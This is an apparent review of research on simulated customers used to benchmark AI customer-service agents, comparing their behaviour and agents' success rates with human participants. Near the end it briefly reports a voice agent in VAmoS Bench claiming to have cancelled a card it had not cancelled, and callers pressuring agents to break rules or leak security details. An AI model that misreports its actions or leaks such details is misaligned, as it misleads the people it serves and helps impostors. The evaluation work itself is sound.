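The human and simulated conditions differed in two small ways besides the customer. The chat window showed participants some of the agent's reasoning and tool calls, which simulated customers don't receive. GPT-5 also screened the human conversations and removed those in which the participant hadn't played the part properly. In a check on 51 conversations, it rejected six that a researcher considered acceptable. The remaining participants were therefore probably more conscientious than the average person.

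### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues summarise how closely a simulator resembles people in the User-Sim Index (USI), the average of six scores from 0 to 100.

| Part | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Communication style (*D*₁) | Message length, very short replies, politeness, repetition, dashes |
| Information pattern (*D*₂) | How many identifying details a message contains, and how early they come |
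| Clarification (*D*₃) | Questions, hedging and expressions of certainty |
| Error reaction (*D*₄) | Emotional or accusing language, and changes of approach |
| Outcome calibration | The agent's success rates with simulated and human customers |
| Evaluation (*E*) | Answers to the survey about the agent |

For the first four parts, a program counts words and patterns in the customer's messages. If a behaviour has the value *M* for the simulator and *H* for people, its score is

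100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

For example, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. The score is 100 × 2 × 1.0 / 30.0, or about 7. The formula depends only on the ratio of the two values, so 1% and 2% give the same score as 30% and 60%.

Outcome calibration uses the expected calibration error (ECE). Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five bands of difficulty, according to the agent's average success rate over all the simulators. The error is the average gap between the two success rates in each band, weighted by the number of tasks:

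ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × |*p*_sim(*b*) − *p*_human(*b*)|

The whole index is then

USI = (*D*₁ + *D*₂ + *D*₃ + *D*₄ + 100 × (1 − ECE) + *E*) / 6

The three groups of participants scored 92.7 when compared with one another, which is about as high as a simulator could reasonably get. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The gap was widest in communication style, where people scored 87.4 and no simulator scored above 60.8.

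More capable models were often no more lifelike. Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 61.7, 13 points below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2. More capable models reliably had a higher index only within OpenAI's GPT series. The ranking of the simulators changed little when Zhou and colleagues repeated the test for five of them with Gemini-3.1-Pro as the agent.

A simulator can do well on one part of the index and poorly on another, so the total is a poor basis for choosing one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an index of 60.3, but its ECE of 0.081 matched the ECE between two groups of people. DeepSeek-V3.1 had a higher index but an ECE of 0.119. A team that only wanted to predict success rates would have done better with Claude.

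A high score on the behavioural parts also doesn't rule out serious faults. The behavioural index from this study detected none of the ten flaws that Zhou, Hsu and colleagues planted in simulated users. That test didn't involve customer service, but the reason for the failure probably applies there too. Counting short messages and polite words across a whole set of conversations can't reveal that a customer accepted the wrong refund.

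### An easier customer

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the differences in behaviour with figures from a few of the simulators.

| Measure | People | Simulated customer |
|---|---|---|
| Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages with a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Identifying details per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
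| Messages that change approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

In one retail task, a customer called Daiki Johnson returns an air purifier. When the agent asked for his name and postcode, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". When the agent later asked which order it was, the participant wasn't sure. The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the same facts in full sentences, confirmed the item, order number and refund method in a single message, and finished in three turns.

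In an airline task, the agent retrieved the wrong booking. The human participant refused to confirm the changes and wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, simulating the user, apologised for its own confusion and suggested a booking to start with. In general, people blamed the agent more often, while simulators tended to try something else.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, in up to 77.8% of conversations. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated customers put the agent in an "easy mode" because they supply complete information, tolerate mistakes and rarely get annoyed.

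The inflation seems real, though 77.8% is the highest figure from 31 simulators and so overstates the typical gap. The explanation is less certain, because nobody changed the behaviours one at a time to see which of them helped the agent. The evidence for some of the behaviours is also weak. The figure for identifying details comes from UserLM-8B, a specially trained model that sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent instead of playing the user. The agent succeeded less often with each of the four specialised models than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' trouble following a complicated brief.

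The figures for error reaction are weaker still, because the program counted emotional words and changes of approach in all messages, not just those that followed a mistake by the agent. In a smaller comparison on 50 tasks, emotional language appeared in 1.3% of messages from both people and GPT-5-mini. The rate for people may be low because paid participants don't get very upset about problems with a product they don't own.

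### Asking the simulator to behave like a person

Zhou and colleagues tried to reduce these differences by describing them in GPT-5-mini's prompt, using the same 50 tasks, half airline and half retail. They instructed the model to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask for clarification, push back, and show frustration after errors.

| Measure | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
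|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11.0% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| Words that fall in the first two messages | 32.0% | 43.0% | 38.0% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6.0% | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| Messages with emotional language | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages that change approach | 12.0% | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Messages with a dash | 1.7% | 59.0% | 73.0% |
| ECE | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| USI | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

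The simulator became less polite and spread its information out a little more, as intended. But it had already hedged about as often as people do before it was told to express uncertainty, and that instruction roughly doubled the rate. The instruction to show frustration made its language less emotional, if anything. Most importantly for anyone using the score, the agent's success rates with the simulator also moved further from its success rates with people.

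Testing one prompt on 50 tasks isn't enough to tell whether prompting works. Still, *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem, in which models exaggerate hand-written instructions about behaviour, and different models do so differently. A prompt that makes one simulator more lifelike may therefore need rewriting for another.

### Does success with a simulator predict success with people?

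To look at individual levels of difficulty, Seshadri and colleagues had GPT-4o play both the agent and the customer on τ-bench's retail tasks. They ran each task five times and grouped the tasks by number of successes into six levels, from zero to five. They then had people play the customer in three tasks from each level, 18 in total, with GPT-4o still as the agent.

The participants came from nine groups. Six were in the United States: white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), each in three age bands. The other three were people aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each group had about 40 people, except for the oldest AAVE group, which had 22. Everyone did four tasks, two of them from the harder half. Seshadri and colleagues removed names and personality traits from the briefs and supplied the opening line, so that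 neither people nor simulators would act out a character.

They then calculated an ECE much like the one in the User-Sim Index, averaging the gap between simulated and human success over the six levels. It was 15.1 percentage points for participants in the United States. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never completed with a simulated customer, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed in three of five simulated runs.

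So the simulated customer made the agent look too weak on the hardest tasks and too strong on moderately difficult ones. The same agent's success rate also varied with the model simulating the customer, from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5 over all 115 retail tasks.

### Why the hardest tasks look different

An underestimate on hard tasks is compatible with the inflation that Zhou and colleagues found, because in both studies the agent did worse with people on average. The simulated success rate over the 18 tasks was 50.0%, which follows from choosing equal numbers of tasks at each rate from 0% to 100% in steps of 20%. With participants in the United States, the rate was 45.2%.

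The underestimate also comes partly from how Seshadri and colleagues chose the tasks. They put a task at the hardest level because all five simulated runs had failed. A success rate can't go below zero, so a single success with a person was enough to make the simulator appear to underestimate the agent. Some of these tasks will have been at that level by chance. An agent that completes a task 30% of the time will fail it five times in a row in about one case in six (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17), and there were 115 retail tasks to pick from. At the 100% level, the simulator can only appear to overestimate the agent.

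Rerunning the original simulator on the 18 chosen tasks would have shown how much of the gap was due to luck. The closest substitute is a later test with a slightly different prompt that asked the simulated customer to be less polite. In that test, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level. The prompt may have caused some of these changes, but levels that change this easily aren't a reliable measure of difficulty.

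The overestimate on moderately difficult tasks is harder to attribute to chance. Those tasks had a simulated success rate of 60%, which chance could have raised or lowered. The average for all retail tasks was 67.8%, so one would expect the rate for the 60% tasks to rise towards that average on a rerun. With people, it fell to 39.0%, though this result covers only three tasks.

Averages hide this pattern. Seshadri and colleagues reported the hardest level, a sixth of their tasks, separately. Zhou and colleagues ran every task with a stronger agent and compared overall success rates, so overestimates elsewhere could offset an underestimate on a few hard tasks. Their difficulty bands were also less affected by chance, because they averaged over many simulators.

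There could also be a real effect. If a simulated customer misreads a brief the same way every time, the agent will fail all five runs, whereas at least some people will read it correctly. Neither study tested this.

### Differences between groups of people

The average for the United States combines two quite different results.

| Group | Agent's success rate | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
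| AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

For speakers of Standard American English, the simulated average of 50.0% was almost exactly right, but only because errors at different difficulty levels cancelled out. For AAVE speakers, it was more than ten percentage points too high. A company that tested its agent only with simulated customers would not have detected this overestimate.

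The gap between the dialects grew with age. Among people aged 18 to 34, the agent's success rate was about 8 points lower with AAVE speakers. Among those aged 55 and over, it was about 19 points lower, though this figure comes from the group with 22 people. The overall difference between dialects remained statistically significant after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The differences between countries were not significant.

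These figures don't establish that dialect itself caused the failures. All the AAVE speakers were Black and all the speakers of Standard American English were white, so the comparison can't separate dialect from other differences between the two groups. The agent took the right action with the wrong details, such as the wrong item or payment method, in 39.0% of conversations with AAVE speakers and 25.2% of those with speakers of Standard American English. A good next step would be to read the conversations with these errors for messages the agent misunderstood.

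Changing the simulator's prompt improved the match for some groups and worsened it for others. The less polite customer was a better match for AAVE speakers, cutting their ECE by 4.9 points, and for Indian and Kenyan participants, but a worse match for Nigerians and speakers of Standard American English. Seshadri and colleagues also gave the simulator a typical name and a city from each country. This cut the error by 7.9 points for India but raised it by 8.6 for Kenya, with no visible change in how the simulated customers wrote. No single simulated customer is likely to be well calibrated for everyone, and adding a name and a city to the prompt is not a dependable way to represent a country.

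### When people and the grader disagree

After each conversation, Zhou and colleagues asked the participant whether the agent had completed the task. The participants often disagreed with the automatic grader. They said the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the episodes that the grader failed, and that it had been unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those the grader passed. Taken at face value, these figures mean that participants were slightly more likely to judge a failed episode successful than a passed one.

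The survey probably explains part of this strange result. One of the answers was "No due to a policy issue, which the agent clearly explained". That is the right answer when a customer wants something the airline forbids and the agent correctly refuses, and the grader gave full marks in 81% of these cases. Zhou and colleagues don't say whether the 33% includes them. If it does, some of the apparent disagreement isn't real, because the customer didn't get what they wanted and the agent was right to refuse.

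The 70.6% of failed conversations that participants thought had succeeded need a different explanation. The success rate was 63.6%, so about 180 of the 495 conversations failed, and participants misjudged about 127 of them.

Faulty answer keys explain some of the conversations that participants called successes but that were scored as failures. The tasks were the original, uncorrected ones, and the score ceilings from Cuadron and colleagues' audit imply that around 24 of the 165 had keys that a correct agent couldn't match. At three conversations per task, that makes about 73 unavoidable failures. Even if participants had called all of those successes, faulty keys would leave more than 50 of the conversations unexplained.

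Some participants will have been satisfied with an outcome the policy forbids. For example, if the brief tells them to want a cancellation and the agent wrongly grants it, they have no reason to complain. Participants could also be mistaken about what the agent did. The grader is right to fail the agent in these cases.

Participants could also make mistakes. Someone playing a customer might overlook a line in the brief and ask to return the wrong item. The agent does as it is told and the participant is satisfied, but the database doesn't match the key. Seshadri and colleagues found that such mistakes are common. They read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers, matched for difficulty, and judged who was responsible for each failure.

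| Responsible for the failure | Simulated customers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

If anything like this held for the larger study, customers straying from the brief would be the biggest source of failures that participants thought were successes. The GPT-5 screening should have removed the worst cases, but it would easily miss one wrong item in an otherwise sensible conversation.

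Im's annotators, who read conversations as outsiders, disagreed with only about one in four failure grades, while the participants here disagreed with seven in ten. The agents, task versions and customers all differed, but the size of the gap suggests that most of the participants' disagreement came from what they wanted and knew rather than from grading errors.

This also affects how to read the 63.6% success rate. Real customers have no brief to misread. They know which lamp they want to return, and if they change their minds, the new choice is the correct one. Some of the failures with participants therefore happened because the participant acted out someone else's wishes incorrectly, which no real customer would do. The agent's success rate with real customers could be higher than 63.6% for this reason, or lower because real customers are more impatient and less clear. Zhou and colleagues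 list role-play among the limits of their study. It weakens the findings about style less than it weakens the claim that simulators inflate success.

Participants also answered survey questions on topics such as efficiency, smoothness and whether they would use the agent again. These answers were almost the same for passed and failed episodes, so a developer can't use the τ-bench reward to learn how customers feel about an agent.

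Asking the simulated customer to rate the agent instead doesn't work well either. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-level scale, and reported much greater willingness to use the agent again. However, it was slightly stricter than people in judging whether the task had succeeded.

### People with needs of their own

Participants in both studies would have lost nothing if the refund had gone to the wrong card. Records of people pursuing their own goals avoid this weakness, but they usually don't include correct answers to score against.

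In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) collected about 1,000 real conversations from two public logs of chatbot use. The conversations covered 16 subjects, from travel planning and job applications to mental health, and in each one the user spent at least four turns on a single task. A language model summarised what each user was trying to do, and seven simulated users then attempted the same task with GPT-4o-mini as the chatbot. Six were ordinary models with a prompt, and the seventh was UserLM, which was trained on real users' messages.

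Liu and colleagues compared the two sets of conversations on eight dimensions of realism.

| Dimension | How the prompted simulators differed from real users |
|---|---|
| Intent | They asked more often for advice on method and for analysis, and less often for facts or finished text |
| Feedback | They praised the chatbot much more |
| Emotion | They expressed more joy |
| Identity | They revealed more about their relationships, past and plans |
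| Knowledge | They came closest to real users on subjects such as job applications, and did worse on general health |
| Length | They wrote 309 to 2,102 words per conversation, against 150 for real users |
| Language | They used a more varied vocabulary, and most were easier to read |
| Errors | Most made far fewer mistakes in grammar and spelling |

Comparing only the style of simulated and real users can easily miss differences in intent. Real users working on a job application mostly asked the chatbot to write or edit the document, while GPT-4o-mini, playing the user, tended to ask how to improve it. A chatbot could do well with such simulated users without being tested on whether it can write a decent CV.

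Although the prompt told the simulators that people are lazy typists who make typos and split information across turns, they wrote at least twice as much as real users. Giving them a more specific persona, such as a newly diagnosed diabetic, made all three models write more and reveal more about themselves. GPT-5.2 went from 659 to 2,102 words per conversation. UserLM was closer to real users on most measures, but wrote too little.

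The method may explain some of the gap in personal details, because the summaries were under 20 words long and left out the user's circumstances, so a simulator had to invent these details or omit them. The comparison also had no tools or grader, so it can't show how much these differences would change an agent's success rate. But it makes it unlikely that excessive politeness and long messages are specific to τ-bench or to comparisons with paid role-players. *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Balog, 2026) also found a significant gap in realism for every simulator it tested on shopping recommendations.

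The sales conversations in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* come closest to having real stakes. An AI sales agent held 2,790 conversations with customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, mostly parents looking for a partner for their child, and the customer paid in 793 of them. The researcher, Liang Chen, gave a simulator the start of a real conversation, had it write the customer's next message, and compared it with the customer's actual message. A second model classified both messages by how close the customer seemed to buying.

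The simulated messages roughly matched the real ones for customers who went on to pay, but showed far too much interest for those who didn't. Customers who didn't pay resisted the sale in 25.1% of their real messages but only 13.5% of the simulated ones, and were weighing up the purchase in 21.9% of the real messages but 40.1% of the simulated ones. For example, one parent wrote "Busy", but the simulated reply asked how much it would cost.

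Chen also told the simulator that it could be bored, impatient or uninterested. This almost eliminated the average bias, but it made every simulated customer more reluctant, including those whose real counterparts bought. The difference between the simulator's errors on buyers and on non-buyers hardly changed. In an overall comparison with real people, the simulator would have appeared fixed. Chen could detect the remaining error only by separating the customers who paid from those who didn't, which isn't possible when every participant is role-playing.

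## Building less cooperative and more human-like simulated users

Prompting a simulator to behave more like a person helped little in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. Developers have also tried giving the simulated customer a persona, adding difficult behaviour with separate software, training a model on messages that real users wrote, and having the customer speak to the agent by phone. All of these make the customer less predictable, so it matters whether the agent can still complete the task.

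### Easy and hard customers

For the telecom tasks, Barres and colleagues wrote two personas. The hard one is the anxious retired librarian who worries about losing her photographs. The easy one is a 41-year-old office administrator who is comfortable with ordinary phone functions, listens patiently and gives detailed feedback on every instruction. Each task got one of these personas, or none, at random.

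A persona should leave the task solvable, because it doesn't change the faults on the phone, the available repairs or the final checks. As expected, agents tended to do better with the administrator than with the librarian. But agents did about as badly with a customer who had no persona as with the librarian, or worse.

Barres and colleagues conclude that developers should test agents with well-defined personas before deployment, but the differences they found between personas may come from which tasks each persona was assigned. Each task had only one persona, so comparing personas means comparing different sets of about 38 tasks, and telecom tasks range from two faults to nine. For an agent that passes 40% of tasks, chance alone would often produce a gap of ten points between sets of that size. Testing four agents doesn't do much to rule this out, because they all faced the same assignment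 of personas to tasks.

If the effect is real, the wording of the easy persona may explain it. The agent can't see the phone, so it depends on what the customer reports, and the easy persona, an administrator, is instructed to report in detail. A customer with no persona has no such instruction and may therefore be a rather uninformative baseline rather than a neutral one.

Running every task with all three versions of the customer would settle the question. Barres and colleagues paid about 15 cents per episode with GPT-4.1 as both agent and customer, so the missing combinations would have cost roughly $33 per trial. Personas could also matter more than this comparison suggests, since telecom scores fell sharply when Xie and colleagues ran an automated search for difficult ways for the customer to talk.

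It is also unclear whether the hard persona makes the simulator itself less reliable. This persona is a librarian who finds step-by-step instructions confusing. A language model could act out that confusion by misreporting a setting, which the standing rules forbid. The τ²-bench audit's table of customer errors does not separate them by persona.

### Difficult behaviour with a complete set of facts

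When a simulated user is based on a persona, the language model determines when the user is difficult. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues use separate software to control more of that timing. They drew four kinds of behaviour from marketing research and logs of real chatbot conversations.

| Behaviour | How the software produces it | Example |
|---|---|---|
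| Unavailable requests | A model adds three wishes to the brief that the agent's tools should not be able to meet | A special meal on the cheapest economy flight |
| Digressions | A model writes small talk and joins it to the customer's message; the customer complains if the agent ignores it | Asking for travel tips while booking a train |
| Impatience | Anger becomes more likely each time the agent reports a failure or is slow to finish | "Stop wasting my time and just get it done!" |
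| Incomplete messages | A model shortens the message in the style of real users, or the software cuts it off | "I want to res" |

To keep the task solvable, the software splits the brief into separate facts and wishes. A tracker, itself a language model, ticks each one off when the customer mentions it. If the software cuts a message short, the tracker marks the lost part as unsent, so the customer still has to say it. If the customer tries to leave before mentioning everything, another model adds the missing information to the message. The check on invalid endings then keeps the customer in the conversation until the agent has had a chance to act.

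After the episode, a language model checks again that the customer delivered everything. Shim and colleagues reran any episode that failed this check until it passed. They found problems in only 37 of 1,230 episodes, and in 18 of those the checker was wrong, for example because it failed to match "Wi-Fi" with "internet". In another ten, the customer had left out something that didn't fit the conversation, such as a fallback flight after the agent had booked the first choice. Rerunning those episodes penalises sensible behaviour, but there were too few to affect the averages much.

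Even if the customer states every fact in the brief, the task may not be solvable, because the customer can then accept the wrong refund, which the tracker isn't designed to catch. The added wishes can also cause problems. In one published example, the customer asks for travel insurance options tailored to their trip, although airline agents can include insurance in a new booking. If an agent sold the customer a policy in response, the database would no longer match the answer key.

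Shim and colleagues ran five agents on 157 of the original τ-bench tasks, four times each.

| Agent | Cooperative | Unavailable requests | Digressions | Impatience | Incomplete messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 45.5% | 41.7% | 39.5% | 45.1% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.4% | 36.8% | 32.3% | 37.6% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 27.9% | 26.6% | 20.4% | 24.8% | 30.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 21.8% | 18.5% | 14.7% | 17.8% | 16.4% |
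| GPT-4.1-nano | 12.0% | 10.0% | 6.8% | 8.8% | 8.0% |

Digressions hurt every agent most, lowering success by about seven points on average. Across τ-bench and the MultiWOZ booking tasks, success fell by an average of 29.1% relative to the cooperative customer. Agents kept up the small talk but more often failed to make a required change to the database.

Some of that loss depends on the step limit. Each agent had 30 steps, and GPT-4.1-nano ran out in 31% of its τ-bench episodes with a digressing customer, compared with 14% with a cooperative one. When Shim and colleagues raised the limit to 50 steps on MultiWOZ, the gap between the two customers narrowed for both agents they tested but didn't close.

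Users' impatience made almost no difference to GPT-4.1-mini's success rate, although apologies rose from 2% to 12% of its messages. When simulated users combined two difficult behaviours, its success rate fell to between 33.8% and 40.9%, depending on the pair. Impatience combined with digressions caused the largest fall, but Shim and colleagues consider this pair unlikely because people who want fast service don't usually stop to chat.

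They also removed the agent's option to transfer customers to a human, along with the eight tasks where a transfer was the right answer. In an earlier test of 240 episodes, GPT-4.1-mini had transferred 17 cooperative customers and 87 impatient ones. Without the option, the agent has to handle the request itself, which makes the results easier to compare. But a company would probably want to know that its agent transfers impatient customers about five times as often.

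Nine annotators compared these simulated customers with simulators whose prompts only described the same behaviours. They judged the new customers more realistic in about 70% of comparisons overall, with results for single behaviours ranging from 67% for digressions to 100% for incomplete messages. This is evidence that the extra software makes simulated customers more realistic than a prompt alone does. Because the annotators chose between two simulators, the comparison doesn't show how closely either one resembles real customers, or how often real customers behave this way.

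The difficult customers were useful for training. A small Qwen agent trained only with cooperative customers passed 91.6% of MultiWOZ tasks when the customer was cooperative, but 61.2% when the customer asked for something unavailable. After training on a mixture of cooperative and difficult customers, the same model passed 93.5% and 85.7%, respectively.

### Models trained on what people write

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flipping the Dialogue* that an assistant is a poor starting point for a simulated user because its training has made it thorough, orderly and cooperative. They started instead with an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model, which had learned to continue text but had not been trained as an assistant. They trained it on about 344,000 real ChatGPT conversations with the roles reversed, so that the resulting model, UserLM, learned to predict the user's next message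 and when the user would leave.

For each conversation, GPT-4o wrote a short summary of what the user wanted, and UserLM received this summary during training. Naous and colleagues included the summaries so that the simulator could be directed to a particular task, but kept them vague because it would mostly repeat a detailed one.

UserLM's messages looked much more human than those of GPT-4o playing a user. An AI-text detector gave UserLM's opening messages an average score of 80% for human authorship, compared with 3% for GPT-4o's and 90% for real users'. UserLM was also better at ending the conversation when the real user had ended it. On a measure that penalizes both missed and premature endings, it scored 63.5 out of 100 and GPT-4o scored 1.4. When the assistant suggested doing something else, UserLM kept to its original request 95% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-4o.

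Naous and colleagues then used the simulators to present 65 mathematics and coding problems to a GPT-4o assistant. The assistant scored 74.6% when GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM did. They consider the lower score more realistic, but they had no results from human users on the same problems for comparison.

UserLM may have caused part of the fall by changing the problems. It conveyed about 76% of the information in the original task, while GPT-4o conveyed 85%, and an assistant can't solve an arithmetic problem if the user leaves out one of the numbers. UserLM also added demands that weren't in the original task in 43.8% of cases, compared with 1.1% for GPT-4o. About a third of these were sample test cases, which are probably harmless. Others required a particular function name or banned built-in functions.

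Real users often add demands as they go, but a τ-bench answer key stays fixed. Suppose UserLM played Mei Davis and asked for the cheapest blue office chair instead of the cheapest of any color. The saving might then differ from the $41.64 in the answer key, and an agent that gave her the correct new figure would fail.

UserLM's training helps explain why a model can sound human and still follow a detailed brief poorly. It learned to produce a plausible next message from a vague aim, so it had no practice keeping to details such as a postcode or an "if and only if" condition. It also lacked the training that teaches assistants to follow long instructions, which partly accounts for their assistant-like tone. Its training examples were at most 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words), and a page of standing rules, a brief and a long support conversation can together exceed that.

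Its success at refusing distractions is consistent with this, because that test required it to stick to one simple question for one turn, whereas Ivan Hernandez's brief has a chain of fallbacks that depend on what the agent says. Zhou and colleagues also attributed their agent's poor results with UserLM to trouble with complicated briefs.

Sounding human in general chat also does not guarantee sounding like a human customer. In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller had a language model judge try to tell simulated τ²-bench customers from real participants. UserLM scored 0.41, where lower is better, and an ordinary Llama model with no persona scored 0.44. The judge could identify both simulators most of the time.

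In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) found another problem with models trained to imitate people's messages. The models copied users' tone well, but they wrote too much and often expressed the opposite opinion.

HumanLM is trained to infer the state of mind behind a person's message. Given a person's profile and something to respond to, such as a news story, the model describes the person's beliefs, goals, values, emotions, position on the issue and way of communicating. A language-model judge compares these descriptions with what the person actually wrote, and reinforcement learning favours the ones that fit. The judge also scores complete replies. The trained model reasons about the person's state of mind before it writes a reply.

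Wu and colleagues trained and tested it on 216,000 responses from 26,000 people, including book reviews, political comments, emails and chatbot conversations. On average, its replies scored 16.3% higher than those of the best alternative, but still only 13.2 out of 100. On chatbot conversations, the data closest to customer service, the improvement was only from 5.83 to 6.08.

In a separate test, 111 people each wrote one reply to a Reddit post and compared it with replies from three models. HumanLM's reply was the closest match for 41.4% of them, compared with 30.6% for the model it was trained from and 27.9% for a version trained only on the quality of complete replies. The test did not involve an agent, tools or a task to complete.

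HumanLM's approach might suit a customer who has to make up their mind during the conversation, but it could make a simulator less faithful to a strict brief. If the brief says to hold out for an "excellent" speed test and most people would settle for "good", a model trained to predict people's reactions might settle too. Jain and Sandhu cite both UserLM and HumanLM as progress towards human-like users, but neither is among the seven models whose fidelity they measured. *UXBench Pro* (2026), which compares simulators with real users' continuations of 150 conversations, scores style separately from content and feedback because a simulator can sound like the user without behaving like them.

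### Customers who speak

τ-Voice keeps the briefs and databases of 278 τ²-bench tasks in retail, airline and telecom, but moves the conversation to a simulated phone line. GPT-4.1 writes the customer's words, and a speech synthesiser reads them in one of seven voices. Under clean conditions, the customer has an American accent and a quiet line. Under realistic conditions, there are varied accents, background noise and short dropouts. The customer may also interrupt, cough or say "hold on" to someone else in the room.

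Sierra designed the simulated customer to be reliable. The simulation's clock runs separately from real time, so the customer can use a capable language model even if it is slow. The customer reads a transcript of the agent's speech, so it can't mishear the agent. Dropouts and bursts of noise follow a fixed schedule for each task, although the wording varies between runs.

| Agent | Text | Voice, clean | Voice, realistic |
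|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 85% | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 54% | – | – |
| xAI voice agent | – | 51% | 38% |
| OpenAI voice agent | – | 49% | 35% |
| Google voice agent | – | 31% | 26% |

Under realistic conditions, the voice agents' success rates were only 30% to 45% of GPT-5's in text. Speech itself explains only part of the gap, because the voice agents use different models and have to answer almost at once, while GPT-5 can reason first. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering, scored only three points higher in text than the best voice agent did on a clean line. Comparing each voice agent's scores on a clean line and under realistic conditions shows the effect of those conditions more clearly, with a drop of five to 14 points. The voice agents date from December 2025 to February 2026, so the absolute scores are already somewhat old.

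Sierra added one kind of difficulty at a time to the retail tasks to separate the causes. On average, accents lowered scores by ten points, interruptions and other turn-taking behaviour by seven, and noise by four. The effect of accents ranged from one point for Google's agent to 18 for xAI's. The accents were synthetic, so Sierra treats this result only as an indication of how the agents would handle real speakers.

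Two raters also examined 91 failed calls and identified who had made the first critical error. They blamed the agent for 79% of the failures on tasks where text agents had succeeded but most voice agents failed even on a clean line. They blamed it for 90% on tasks where most voice agents had succeeded on a clean line but failed under realistic conditions. The raters agreed on 84% of calls before discussing the rest.

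The agents most often made logical errors (29 calls) or misheard the customer (26 calls). Many calls failed at the start because the agent couldn't get the customer's name or email address right, even when the customer spelled it out. In its summary for the ICML conference, Sierra describes most of the failures as lapses in things people do without thinking, such as asking for confirmation before an irreversible change.

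Sierra concludes that the failures mainly reflect the agents. That seems right for these calls, but the choice of tasks favours the conclusion. Other agents, or the same agents on a better line, had already solved every task in the sample. This would exclude most tasks with a wrong answer key or a brief that the customer regularly gets wrong. The figures of 79% and 90% therefore shouldn't be applied to τ-Voice failures in general.

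*VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tests 11 complete voice systems on calls to a fictional bank. The caller has a request about a bank card, such as replacing it, and in 32 of the 100 scenarios tries to push the agent into breaking the rules. Each system handled every scenario three times, for 3,300 calls in all. Success rates ranged from 43% to 71%.

A language-model judge reads the conversation along with the agent's tool calls and their results, instead of comparing databases. It can fail an agent that takes the right actions in the wrong order or gives away private information. In one scenario, an unverified caller tries to find out which of their security details was wrong. The agents passed only 13 of 33 such calls. They often failed because they refused the request but revealed something that would help an impostor try again. In another case, an agent said it had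 cancelled a pending replacement card and ordered a new one, but it had only ordered the new one.

A demanding caller didn't necessarily make the call harder. The systems passed 73.4% of the calls in which the caller pressured them, 65.8% of simple cooperative calls, and 52.2% of calls that needed several steps. Refusing an improper request often takes fewer steps than carrying out a proper one.

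Failures are harder to trace to a cause in VAmoS Bench than in τ-Voice. The callers have different accents and speaking styles, but Meyer and colleagues didn't vary these while keeping the rest of the scenario fixed. They also didn't check the judge against human verdicts or audit the callers for mistakes. A failed call could therefore be due to the agent, the simulated caller or the judge.

### Separating the agent's failures from the customer's

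A more difficult simulated customer can lower an agent's score without exposing any weakness in the agent. Suppose an agent passes half of the episodes in which the customer makes no critical error and fails all the others. If critical errors occur in 6% of episodes, the agent scores 47%. If a new persona or style of speech raises the error rate to 20%, the agent scores 40%, though it is no less capable. That seven-point fall is as large as the average effect of digressions on τ-bench.

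The fix is to count the simulated customer's errors under both the plain and the difficult conditions, using the same tasks and the same agent. None of the work on personas, difficult behaviour or trained user models described here reports such a count. Shim and colleagues come closest by checking that every fact reaches the agent, but this covers only one kind of error. τ-Voice assigns blame for errors in a sample of calls, but the calls in each group come from different tasks.

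Jain and Sandhu's checklists could provide the count, since they score the customer separately from the agent and detect goal deviation, the customer error most closely tied to failed episodes. They would first need some adjustment, because a customer whose message breaks off before the order number has withheld information the agent asked for. That is a fault under the standing rules, but it is what the difficult version is supposed to do.

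Kantharuban and Mueller compare blame in simulated and real conversations. Their method, CUE, turns a recorded conversation into a numerical description of how the user behaved, and then into written persona instructions for an ordinary language model. Because the simulator runs on an ordinary model, it can still follow instructions as well as an assistant can, unlike UserLM. They applied CUE to 483 of the episodes that Zhou and colleagues recorded with human participants, giving the simulator each participant's task and a persona based on that participant.

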